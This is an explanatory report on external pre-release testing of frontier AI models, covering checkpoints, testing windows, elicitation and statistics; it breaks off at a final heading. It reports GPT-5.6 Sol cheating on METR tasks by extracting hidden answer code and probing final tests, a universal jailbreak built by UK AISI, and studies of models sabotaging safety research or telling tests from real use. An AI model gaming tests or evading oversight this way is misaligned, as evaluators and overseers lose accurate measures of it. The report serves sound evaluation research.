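# Which model is tested, and for how long: checkpoints and testing windows in external AI evaluations

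## How a model is tested on its way to release

Before a company releases a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, it tests the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It runs most of those tests itself. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also give early access to a few external evaluators, outside organisations that run their own tests and report back before launch. This is meant to provide a check by people with less at stake in the launch. The model they receive is often still in training, and they may have it for only days or weeks.

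### From pretraining to launch

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, are a useful example because they are one model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes the main steps in making the model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, normally published on the day of release.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic built this collection from public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. After pretraining, a model can continue a passage convincingly but is a poor assistant.

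Post-training is all the training after that. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn this way to try different strategies and to recognise their own mistakes. Post-training also includes safety training, which OpenAI used to make Astra stricter with users under 18. Both what a model can do and what it will agree to do can therefore change until post-training ends.

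While training a model, the developer saves copies of its weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Developers also make "helpful-only" variants, which answer any request, including harmful ones. These variants get their own post-training, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains, so their weights differ somewhat from those of the release model. The broader term "reduced-refusal model" also covers a model whose filters the developer has weakened or switched off for testers.

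Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, then judges the risk from the abilities of what it calls the "production release candidate" and from the trend across earlier snapshots. When the developer is satisfied with a candidate, it stops training and freezes the weights, which become the release checkpoint. Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and came out on September 1, so the released weights were at most three months old, and nobody inside or outside the company can have tested them for longer than that.

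Safeguards are measures against misuse. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, and the other safeguards operate outside the model: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and action against the accounts of people who abuse it. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter uses a probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity, to screen all traffic and pass on whatever looks related to hacking. A second AI model then uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged request instead.

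The filter fired so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that the company treats Fable 5.1's hacking ability as nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced full working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic offers the version with looser safeguards, Mythos 5.1, only to vetted users. Claims about what the model can do in cybersecurity therefore need to specify whether they refer to Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1.

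A deployed system is the release checkpoint together with its safeguards, tools, settings and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of a conversation). Safety instructions in the claude.ai app's system prompt, for example, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. The same sequence still holds for Anthropic's newest models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the company's account of how it trained them.

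Outside testers usually come in near the end, once post-training has produced a strong candidate. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. The experts who tested whether it could help with biological and chemical weapons generally used a snapshot that Anthropic described as "earlier (but representative)". By the time outside testing starts, a company's own staff may already be using the model in their daily work. This is one reason some evaluators want outside testing to start during training, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

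### What outsiders test for, and who they are

Most outside tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or carrying out long chains of actions without human direction. The cheapest method is a set of questions that software can grade. Evaluators also set the model practical tasks, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

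A low score is hard to interpret because the tester may not have found the right way to ask. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual methods: rewriting prompts, adjusting settings, giving the model extra training on the subject, and building a scaffold. A scaffold is software around the model that lets it use tools, recover from errors and act over many steps.

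One of Anthropic's own cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 shows the effect on a small scale. The model had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, and could capture up to 16 flags marking its progress on each. In a single uninterrupted attempt, it captured 11.80 on average. When the test software prompted it to continue each time it gave up early, the average rose to 12.61, a modest gain from a very simple change. Better scaffolds and extra training take longer, and AISI concedes that its own methods need much more work before it could claim to have found the upper limit of a model's abilities.

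Harmful tendencies are separate from dangerous capabilities, since a model may be able to do something dangerous but never do it unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI lab and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. If a model can, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

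Testers also check the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past refusals and filters, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in a web page or document that the model reads on a user's behalf.

Each kind of test needs a different version of the model. Testers measuring a dangerous ability want a model that does not refuse. Refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in some biology tests, so Anthropic took several reported figures from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Tendencies are best measured on the weights that will ship, because further post-training could change how the model behaves. A test of safeguards needs the whole deployed system, which the developer can assemble only once the weights and filters are ready. AISI therefore asks for the helpful-only model, the model due for release, and the ability to turn safeguards on and off. OpenAI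 gave versions of GPT-5 with and without safety measures to organisations testing it for cyber and biological risks.

The best-known evaluator is METR, which focuses on what models can do autonomously and says it takes no payment for the work. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run evaluations since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and covers misuse, autonomy and safeguards with the resources of a government. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Among more specialised organisations, SecureBio works on biological risk, Irregular on cybersecurity, and Gray Swan on jailbreaks and prompt injection. The consultancy Accenture was also working with Anthropic as an evaluator in October 2026, according to Anthropic's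 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Outside assessors sometimes review a developer's methods and results as well as, or instead of, running their own tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups have the computing infrastructure to repeat that, so OpenAI had outside reviewers spend several weeks examining the procedure and the results, and it changed the procedure in response. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member, and METR supplemented this with its own tests. Information from the developer lets an evaluator say more in a short window, but the evaluator has to rely on the developer for it.

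### Why developers hand over unfinished models

The practice dates from GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe that model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The whole effort spanned seven months, but these dates don't establish how long any one tester had. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests on unfinished models, which it calls "early model checkpoints", since the GPT-4 launch. METR's earliest published evaluation, of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, is dated March 17, 2023. METR has now published fifteen evaluations, twelve in partnership with the developer and three of Chinese models without the companies' involvement.

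The simplest reason developers give evaluators an unfinished model is that the finished one doesn't exist yet. Developers keep improving a model through post-training until late in the process, and its weights aren't final until that work ends. An evaluator who insisted on testing the release checkpoint couldn't start until then, when the launch would already be close.

Launches also follow one another quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and their successors on November 9, the date of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR published a report on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22. That makes four model generations in less than sixteen weeks. Competition with OpenAI and Google is the most likely explanation, though this is an inference from the dates. A company that expects a rival's launch has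 a reason not to hold back a finished model for a month while outsiders test it.

Developers also need findings early enough to act on them. Before the model is frozen, a developer can fix a problem with further training. Afterwards it can add filters, restrict access, postpone the launch or reopen training, but the last two are expensive. AISI therefore asks for enough time to test a model rigorously, check the quality of the results and report to the company before deployment. A report published on launch day may inform the public, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release. Early access therefore serves safety as well as the company's schedule, and a developer that shares an unfinished checkpoint is not necessarily being careless.

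### Two questions about any outside test

How far the public can rely on such a test depends first on whether the tested model was the one released. The weights may have changed if training continued after the testers received their copy. The safeguards may also have changed while the weights stayed the same. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that this happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that UK AISI was unable to verify the final safeguard configuration. A developer can answer that the tested copy was near-final or representative, meaning close enough to the release checkpoint for the results to carry over. That may well be true, but usually only the developer can compare the two copies, so outsiders have to trust the claim or rerun some of the tests.

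The other question is whether the evaluator had enough time. The access window is the period before release when an evaluator can use the model. Working time is the time the evaluator spends testing within that window, and it can be much shorter if the connection fails or the developer replaces the checkpoint halfway through. Time matters most for elicitation, because finding a dangerous ability on the first day is a definite result, but an evaluator who finds none in a week may only have needed a second week.

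Giving testers more time conflicts with having them test the model that will be released. Handing the model over earlier allows more testing but widens the gap between what the testers see and what the public gets. Waiting for the frozen weights removes that gap but uses up testing time. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models sufficiently similar to the one due for release, with the results then validated in some way. It regards how to define "similar" and how to validate the results as open scientific questions.

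## How long outside evaluators have had

Developers often don't report how long an outside evaluator had with a model, and those that do use no common format. The evidence consists of scattered sentences in system cards and evaluators' reports. The fullest collection is Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, posted on Substack under the name miclchen. Chen had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, do the research, then spot-checked and corrected the results. He advises readers who need verified information to consult the original documents.

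Three of the entries match those originals. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) lists 15 days for METR's work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested that model from April 2 to 9. METR wrote that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. For the other models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the table below relies on Chen and on the passages Chen quotes. The later entries come from METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol and from the system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The table ends on September 3, 2026, before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and the newest models from Anthropic and Google.

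A dash means that the source in the last column gives no separate figure.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access window | Working time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | – (recruiting began about 7 months earlier) | – | Chen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | – | Chen |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Red-teamers recruited by OpenAI | About 2.5 months (inferred) | – | Chen |
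| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | METR | From August 28 | 12 days | Chen |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | METR | From September 3 | 6 days | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | Chen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | OpenAI; Chen |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | METR; Chen |
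| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | From September 22 | Under a week | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | Apollo Research | – | Under a week | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | From November 4 | 2 weeks | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | From November 13 | 8 days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Chen |
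| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | – | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Apollo Research | From January 24 | Less than the 12 days to launch | Chen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | SecureBio | – | April 2–9 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular, Apollo Research | – | – | OpenAI |
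| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 (to partners) | METR | – | – | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Apollo Research | – | 3 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | UK AISI | – | "Limited", no figure | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan | – | – | OpenAI |

### Why one test can have several lengths

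Chen warns that an evaluator that gets a model seven days before launch may not test it for all seven. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming, so a reader could fairly say the test lasted seven days or two. METR's work on GPT-5 raises the same problem over a longer period. METR received the first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, and the model launched on August 7. The public documents don't make clear whether METR could still use the model in that last week.

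How much testing an evaluator can do also depends on its access, which a count of days alone would miss. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research spent three days on GPT-6 Astra, but for only two of those days it had high-throughput access (fast enough to run tests in bulk) to a checkpoint that showed its reasoning. In that time it ran one simulated task 10,000 times and added 20,000 control runs.

The figures also don't include headcount. Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts test several checkpoints of GPT-5's reasoning version over several weeks, which may well have taken more person-hours than any evaluation in the table. The table excludes this work because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and, as Chen points out, not an independent third party.

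The reported length of a test depends on how the days are counted, and when a test lasts about a week or less, a day or two is a large share of the total. METR tested o1-preview from September 3 to September 9, 2024, which Chen lists as six days. Counting both the first and last day gives seven, and leaving out the weekend as well gives five. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, and here Chen counts both end dates and gets eight. Counted the same way, the two tests differ by one day, although Chen's figures imply two. UK AISI's three days on Claude Opus 4.6 were working days, so they could have spanned five calendar days if a weekend fell in between.

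Different ways of counting days may also explain why OpenAI and METR give different figures for o3. OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR put it at three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. But "spanned" sounds like calendar days, and in that case METR was probably including time for analysis and writing after the tests had finished. There is a similar gap for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR described two weeks of work, but it had preliminary findings ready on November 14, ten days after it received the first checkpoint.

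For a company deciding whether to launch, the date of those first findings matters more than the total testing time. OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after METR's preliminary results, o1-preview three days after METR stopped testing it, and GPT-5.5 two weeks after SecureBio finished. UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on a Thursday and worked for eight days, so it finished the following Thursday or Friday. Anthropic released the model that Monday, leaving little more than a weekend to act on the results.

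There is almost no record of how much notice evaluators got before access began. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, and Anthropic launched the model a week later. Anthropic called this "fairly short notice" in a passage that Chen quotes. An evaluator told a month ahead can have its staff free and its test software working when access starts, while one told a few days ahead has to do some of that preparation during the testing window. Two windows of equal length can therefore allow very different amounts of testing.

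New checkpoints also take up testing time, because an evaluator has to repeat at least some of its tests on an updated model. SecureBio tested two checkpoints in its eight days with GPT-5.5. Unless it had both from the start, it had less than eight days to test the later one, which was presumably closer to the released model. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and another on the Monday. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for the one described to it as the representative launch candidate.

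A long testing window can fall mostly on versions that were never released. OpenAI gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidate, but it describes METR's 15 days as work on "earlier checkpoints". METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version, but the length of its testing is not public.

A launch date can also be ambiguous, as it is for GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World reported that OpenAI gave the model to "trusted partners" on June 26, 2026, and METR published its report the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes a worldwide launch, is dated July 9. A testing window measured back from "release" could therefore differ by 13 days, depending on which date the evaluator uses.

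### Tests without a published length

Most outside tests have no published length. OpenAI names five outside organisations that tested GPT-5.5 but gives dates for only one, SecureBio. It gives no start date or duration for CAISI's tests of biological and cyber abilities, UK AISI's tests of cyber abilities and safeguards, or the evaluations by Irregular and Apollo. According to the card, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. This gives little indication of how long UK AISI had the model.

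The GPT-6 Astra card gives no more detail. Gray Swan, UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular all contributed results, and four private red-teaming organisations that OpenAI does not name tested the safeguards. The card gives a testing time only for Apollo, which had three days. UK AISI reported a "limited amount of testing time" and could not complete part of its planned work. The main card has no section on METR, which had tested several of OpenAI's earlier models, so the longest series of comparable figures for OpenAI's models is missing the company's most capable release at the time.

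These gaps bias the table, though it is hard to say in which direction. Evaluators have most reason to mention time when it limited their conclusions. METR wrote that it had worked on o3 over "only" three weeks, and Apollo's short window on Astra is reported alongside a warning about how little its results prove. If evaluators who had enough time tend not to mention it, the table makes outside testing look more rushed than it usually is. But a company that allowed two days has an obvious reason to leave the number out, and an evaluator that hopes for access to the next model has some reason not to insist on including it. If such omissions are common, the typical window is shorter than the table suggests. Neither effect can be measured while disclosure is voluntary.

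Most of what the public knows about the time allowed to UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo comes from system cards, which are the developers' own documents. Evaluators' reports give a partial check, but METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. There is no sign that OpenAI removed any dates, but a reader cannot tell whether a missing date reflects a company's preference or an evaluator's habit.

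The coverage is also narrow. Nine of the table's 24 rows are METR's, so its practice heavily affects any average. All but one concern OpenAI or Anthropic. The exception is Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, whose testing window is given as "a number of weeks", which could mean three or ten. Chen's list has no entry for any other developer.

### Whether testing time has fallen

The best-known claim that testing time has shrunk comes from the April 2025 Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Eight people familiar with the company's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups now had days to do evaluations they had once had months for. Some of the people testing o3, which was about to launch, had less than a week. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered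 only two months in.

OpenAI replied that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous and described both in-house and outside testing, but their account fits the public record fairly well. The o3 system card, published within a week of the article, lists 15 days for METR, which is consistent with the claim that *some* testers had less than a week. Different evaluators often get different amounts of time with the same model, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Claude Opus 4.6.

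OpenAI's point about automation is partly convincing. Apollo's 30,000 runs in three days would have been impossible by hand, and an evaluator with a finished test suite can apply it to a new model quickly. Automation helps much less when a model behaves in a way the existing tests were not built for. Apollo expected the experiments it needed for Claude Opus 4.6 to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. OpenAI's point is therefore more convincing for its own standard tests than for outsiders investigating something new.

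Going by these figures, testing time fell from months to days or weeks between GPT-4 and the autumn of 2024, when METR had six days with o1-preview. The size of the fall is uncertain because the entries for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover whole testing campaigns, not one tester's access. GPT-4o's red-teamers worked on several snapshots and continued until late June 2024, about six weeks after the launch. Comparing their two and a half months with METR's six days may overstate the drop for any single evaluator.

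Testing windows did not generally shorten after 2024. METR had about a week with each of the two models it tested in February 2025, two to three weeks with o3 in April, and three with GPT-5 in August. It had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. METR's time grew in the months after the Financial Times article and then settled at about two weeks, at least double what it had for o1-preview. Of these models, only GPT-5 had an access window, counted from first checkpoint to launch, that reached the 20 business days the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

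The other evaluators had less time. UK AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had under a week with Sonnet 4.5 and three days with GPT-6 Astra. The windows tend to get shorter, but there are only five figures, they mix calendar and working days, and Apollo's two come from different companies' models. They are equally consistent with a real trend toward less time for some evaluators in 2026 and with a couple of rushed launches.

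The figures also don't show why any particular window was short. The company may have been hurrying to match a rival, the final checkpoint may have arrived late, or the evaluator may have been too busy with other models to use a longer window. UK AISI's three working days on Opus 4.6 would look the same in the table in each case.

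## How much time a credible evaluation takes

METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, about as long as it needs to run its standard test once. The process "typically takes at least 1-2 weeks of calendar time", according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That estimate assumes a finished set of tasks and staff who have already measured dozens of models with it. An earlier protocol, METR (2024), described a fuller procedure in which evaluators would also retrain the model to use tools better and repeat the tests until the result was statistically clear. METR aimed to make that procedure something a small team could finish in around a month on a budget of a few million dollars.

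Most of the work goes into making a negative finding trustworthy, because a model can fail for many reasons unrelated to its abilities, and the evaluator has to find and remove them.

### From connection to final score

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR has the model attempt more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each takes a human expert. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually works several times faster than the human.

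The evaluation starts with the connection. For an unreleased model, METR sets up access controls and debugs unfamiliar behaviour in the API, the interface through which its software sends requests to the developer's servers. METR gives no separate time for this. A poor connection also causes trouble later on. When METR tested Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model, an unreliable API made it hard to raise the token budget, the cap on how much text a model may process in one attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.)

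METR then adapts the scaffold. It chooses among several, tries them on a small "dev set" of practice tasks, and fixes the problems it finds. The tasks that count towards the score stay in a separate test set, because tuning the scaffold on them would mean the score measured the tuning as well as the model. Even models METR has measured before can need significant scaffold changes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new software in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some of the oldest would have needed such changes.

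Someone has to work out what each failure in the practice runs means. In its March guidelines, METR (2024) called a failure "spurious" if it had an easy fix that would work on any task. For example, the scaffold might have cut off the instructions, or the model might have submitted an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. METR also recognised "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task could hurt performance on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks.

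METR advised evaluators to remove the spurious failures on the practice tasks, seriously try to remove the others, and then run those tasks again. They could stop repeating this once they had dealt with every major type of failure, or once they had addressed the five most important causes and new ones kept appearing. Without the second condition, the process might never end. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, and it described them as informed guesses.

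METR runs the test set only after that, making six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 in all. This should take roughly a day, but METR often has to restart because its infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. The 2024 guidelines list typical faults, such as incorrect automatic scoring, a missing file, instructions with two reasonable readings, or a website that blocks the agent as a bot. Attempts can also fail when too many queue for the same model, because an agent may stall halfway through an interactive task and its session may expire before it resumes.

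A fault takes the most time to fix when the evaluator finds it late. The evaluator has to repair the task and repeat every attempt at it, and should ideally run older models on the new version so that the scores remain comparable.

In the final review, METR searches both automatically and by hand for reward hacks, runs in which the model got the score without doing the task. Several reviewers check the flagged runs and decide on any score changes. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asked for additional steps: someone should read every run that fell short of full marks and write down why, and the team should try the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities it already knew.

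### What more computers can shorten

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any evaluator. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, the model gets 6 attempts at each, and an attempt lasts 10 hours. If the evaluator runs 100 of the 300 attempts at once, one pass through the test takes three batches, or 30 hours.

If people read every transcript (the full record of what the model did in an attempt) at 20 minutes each, one pass takes 100 person-hours. Three passes, to allow for repairs and re-runs, take 300 person-hours, so three readers would each spend 100 hours, or twelve and a half working days. Connecting to the model, adapting the scaffold and writing the report take additional time.

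| Illustrative set-up | Running time, one pass | Reading per person, one pass | Running time, three passes | Reading per person, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts at once, 3 readers | 30 hours | 33 hours | 90 hours | 100 hours |
| 300 at once, 3 readers | 10 hours | 33 hours | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| 1,000 at once, 3 readers | 10 hours | 33 hours | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| 100 at once, 6 readers | 30 hours | 17 hours | 90 hours | 50 hours |
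| 100 at once, 3 readers, attempts of 30 hours | 90 hours | 33 hours or more | 270 hours | 100 hours or more |

Tripling the number of parallel attempts cuts a pass from 30 hours to 10. Adding computers beyond that doesn't help, because a pass can't be shorter than its longest attempt. The reading time doesn't change. UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 would not have been enough to do the reading for a single pass in this example.

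Evaluators don't have to work exactly like this. If half the attempts succeed and the team reads only the failures, it has half as much to read. At METR's scale some shortcut is unavoidable, since reading 1,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take one person more than eight weeks. But a team that skips the successes won't notice when the model has cheated.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 sustained vulnerability research for several days in the company's own tests on widely used software, in campaigns that were partly supervised and redirected along the way. An outside team with a one-week window could run a three-day campaign twice, with one day left to fix problems from the first run.

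Designing new tests is slower still. Someone has to invent the task, check that it can be solved, write the scoring, and find out how long it takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Timing one expert on a 16-hour task takes at least two working days.

An evaluator can prepare its tests before the model arrives, except for tests of behaviour that nobody expected. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt existing ones, build special scaffolds or re-run failed tests. Evaluators can still find obvious vulnerabilities and roughly estimate ability with existing tools. Charnock and colleagues assume a fixed team size, so more days always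 mean more expert hours. A developer that offers a fixed window to a larger team gets some of the benefit of a longer window, mostly in reading.

### How many attempts are enough

The number of attempts limits what an evaluator can conclude, however carefully the team reads the transcripts. If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, the evaluator can rule out only success rates above about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. This bound is the success rate *p* at which 30 straight failures would occur 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 and *p* ≈ 0.095. With six failures out of six, the bound is 39%.

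An evaluator can easily miss a 10% success rate, which can still be dangerous because an attacker can try repeatedly. At that rate, 30 independent attempts produce at least one success about 96% of the time. The attempts may also be cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of around $10 per run at a high token limit, so 30 runs would cost about $300. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate from 10% to 1% would take the evaluator about 300 attempts at a single task, as many as the worked example allows for all 50 tasks.

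UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 show how much a result can depend on the number of attempts. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. If its true success rate was 10%, there was about a 35% chance that all ten attempts would fail and the model would appear unable to do it. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt per task and 90.5% when any success in five attempts counted.

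Extra attempts help more on some tasks than on others. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator short of time can skip the tasks the model always solves. The tasks it has always failed need the extra attempts, since it might still solve them occasionally.

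An evaluator also needs more attempts, and so more time, as a model's capability approaches the level of concern. METR's 2024 protocol was meant to show that a model fell below a danger threshold. If the range of statistical uncertainty still included the threshold after one attempt per task, the evaluator had to keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole range fell below it, or else treat the model as dangerous. A weak model could pass after one round, but a model just under the threshold might need many, because halving the range takes roughly four times as many attempts.

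### How far the result can move

The clearest early case of a team running out of time to interpret failures dates from 2024, when METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither outperformed the best public model METR had tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities" because the models reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had improved their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

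In METR's work on the o1 series in late 2024, about 70% of the observed failures counted as spurious, which probably overstates how much the models were held back. A METR researcher cautioned that the category was broad and guessed, from experience with earlier models, that a small effort could fix only about half of such failures. If a model failed 60 attempts out of 100, 42 of the failures would be spurious, and fixing half of those could still raise its successes from 40 to 61. METR saw substantial gains on o1-preview after only a few days of work.

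Evaluators can spend little time on elicitation even when no launch is approaching. In June 2025 METR published tests of six models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, all already public. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, but spent only about one workday per model on elicitation. METR acknowledged that the models might have performed much better with other scaffolds.

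A day of elicitation was probably enough for those tests. The strongest of the six models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had a time horizon of about 31 minutes (plausible range 13 to 64), compared with 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about level with the leading models of late 2024. Better elicitation might have shifted that comparison by a few months, but it is unlikely to have revealed a model that could work alone for days. A day of elicitation on one of today's strongest models would support a much weaker conclusion.

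A small token budget can hide a model's ability, as a poor scaffold can. Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models tended to get stuck early. AISI and Irregular then ran part of their private test sets with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and found that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to determine exact success rates.

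AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes twice as much time and money as the one before. A model stops when it solves a task, but a failing model continues until it reaches the limit. Raising the limit fivefold can therefore make failed attempts, which determine when a pass ends, about five times as long.

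When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 before the launch in April 2026, it allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its narrower tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks. Performance was still improving at both limits, so the published scores are best read as minimums. OpenAI's account doesn't explain whether time, cost or the usual settings determined these limits.

The finding may not apply outside hacking. AISI cites METR results suggesting that larger budgets don't help in the same way on some software engineering tasks, and METR expected them to help little for five of the six Chinese models it tested. An evaluator can check whether a budget is large enough by plotting success against tokens and seeing where the line flattens, but this requires running some attempts well past the point where they seem worthwhile.

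METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and more attempts or tokens would not have solved this problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal how the final tests worked.

METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The uncertainty within each method was also wide. The 11.3-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 40 hours, and the 71-hour estimate had a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time human work at the upper end. Excluding the attempts with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been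 most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

All three figures came from the same attempts. To choose between them, an evaluator has to read transcripts and decide what the model was doing. To get a better figure, it has to close the loopholes, check that the tasks still work, and run them again. METR blamed the cheating and did not claim that a longer window would have solved the problem. But more computers speed up careful reading and task repair less than they speed up the other parts of an evaluation.

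### Whether developers would do it better

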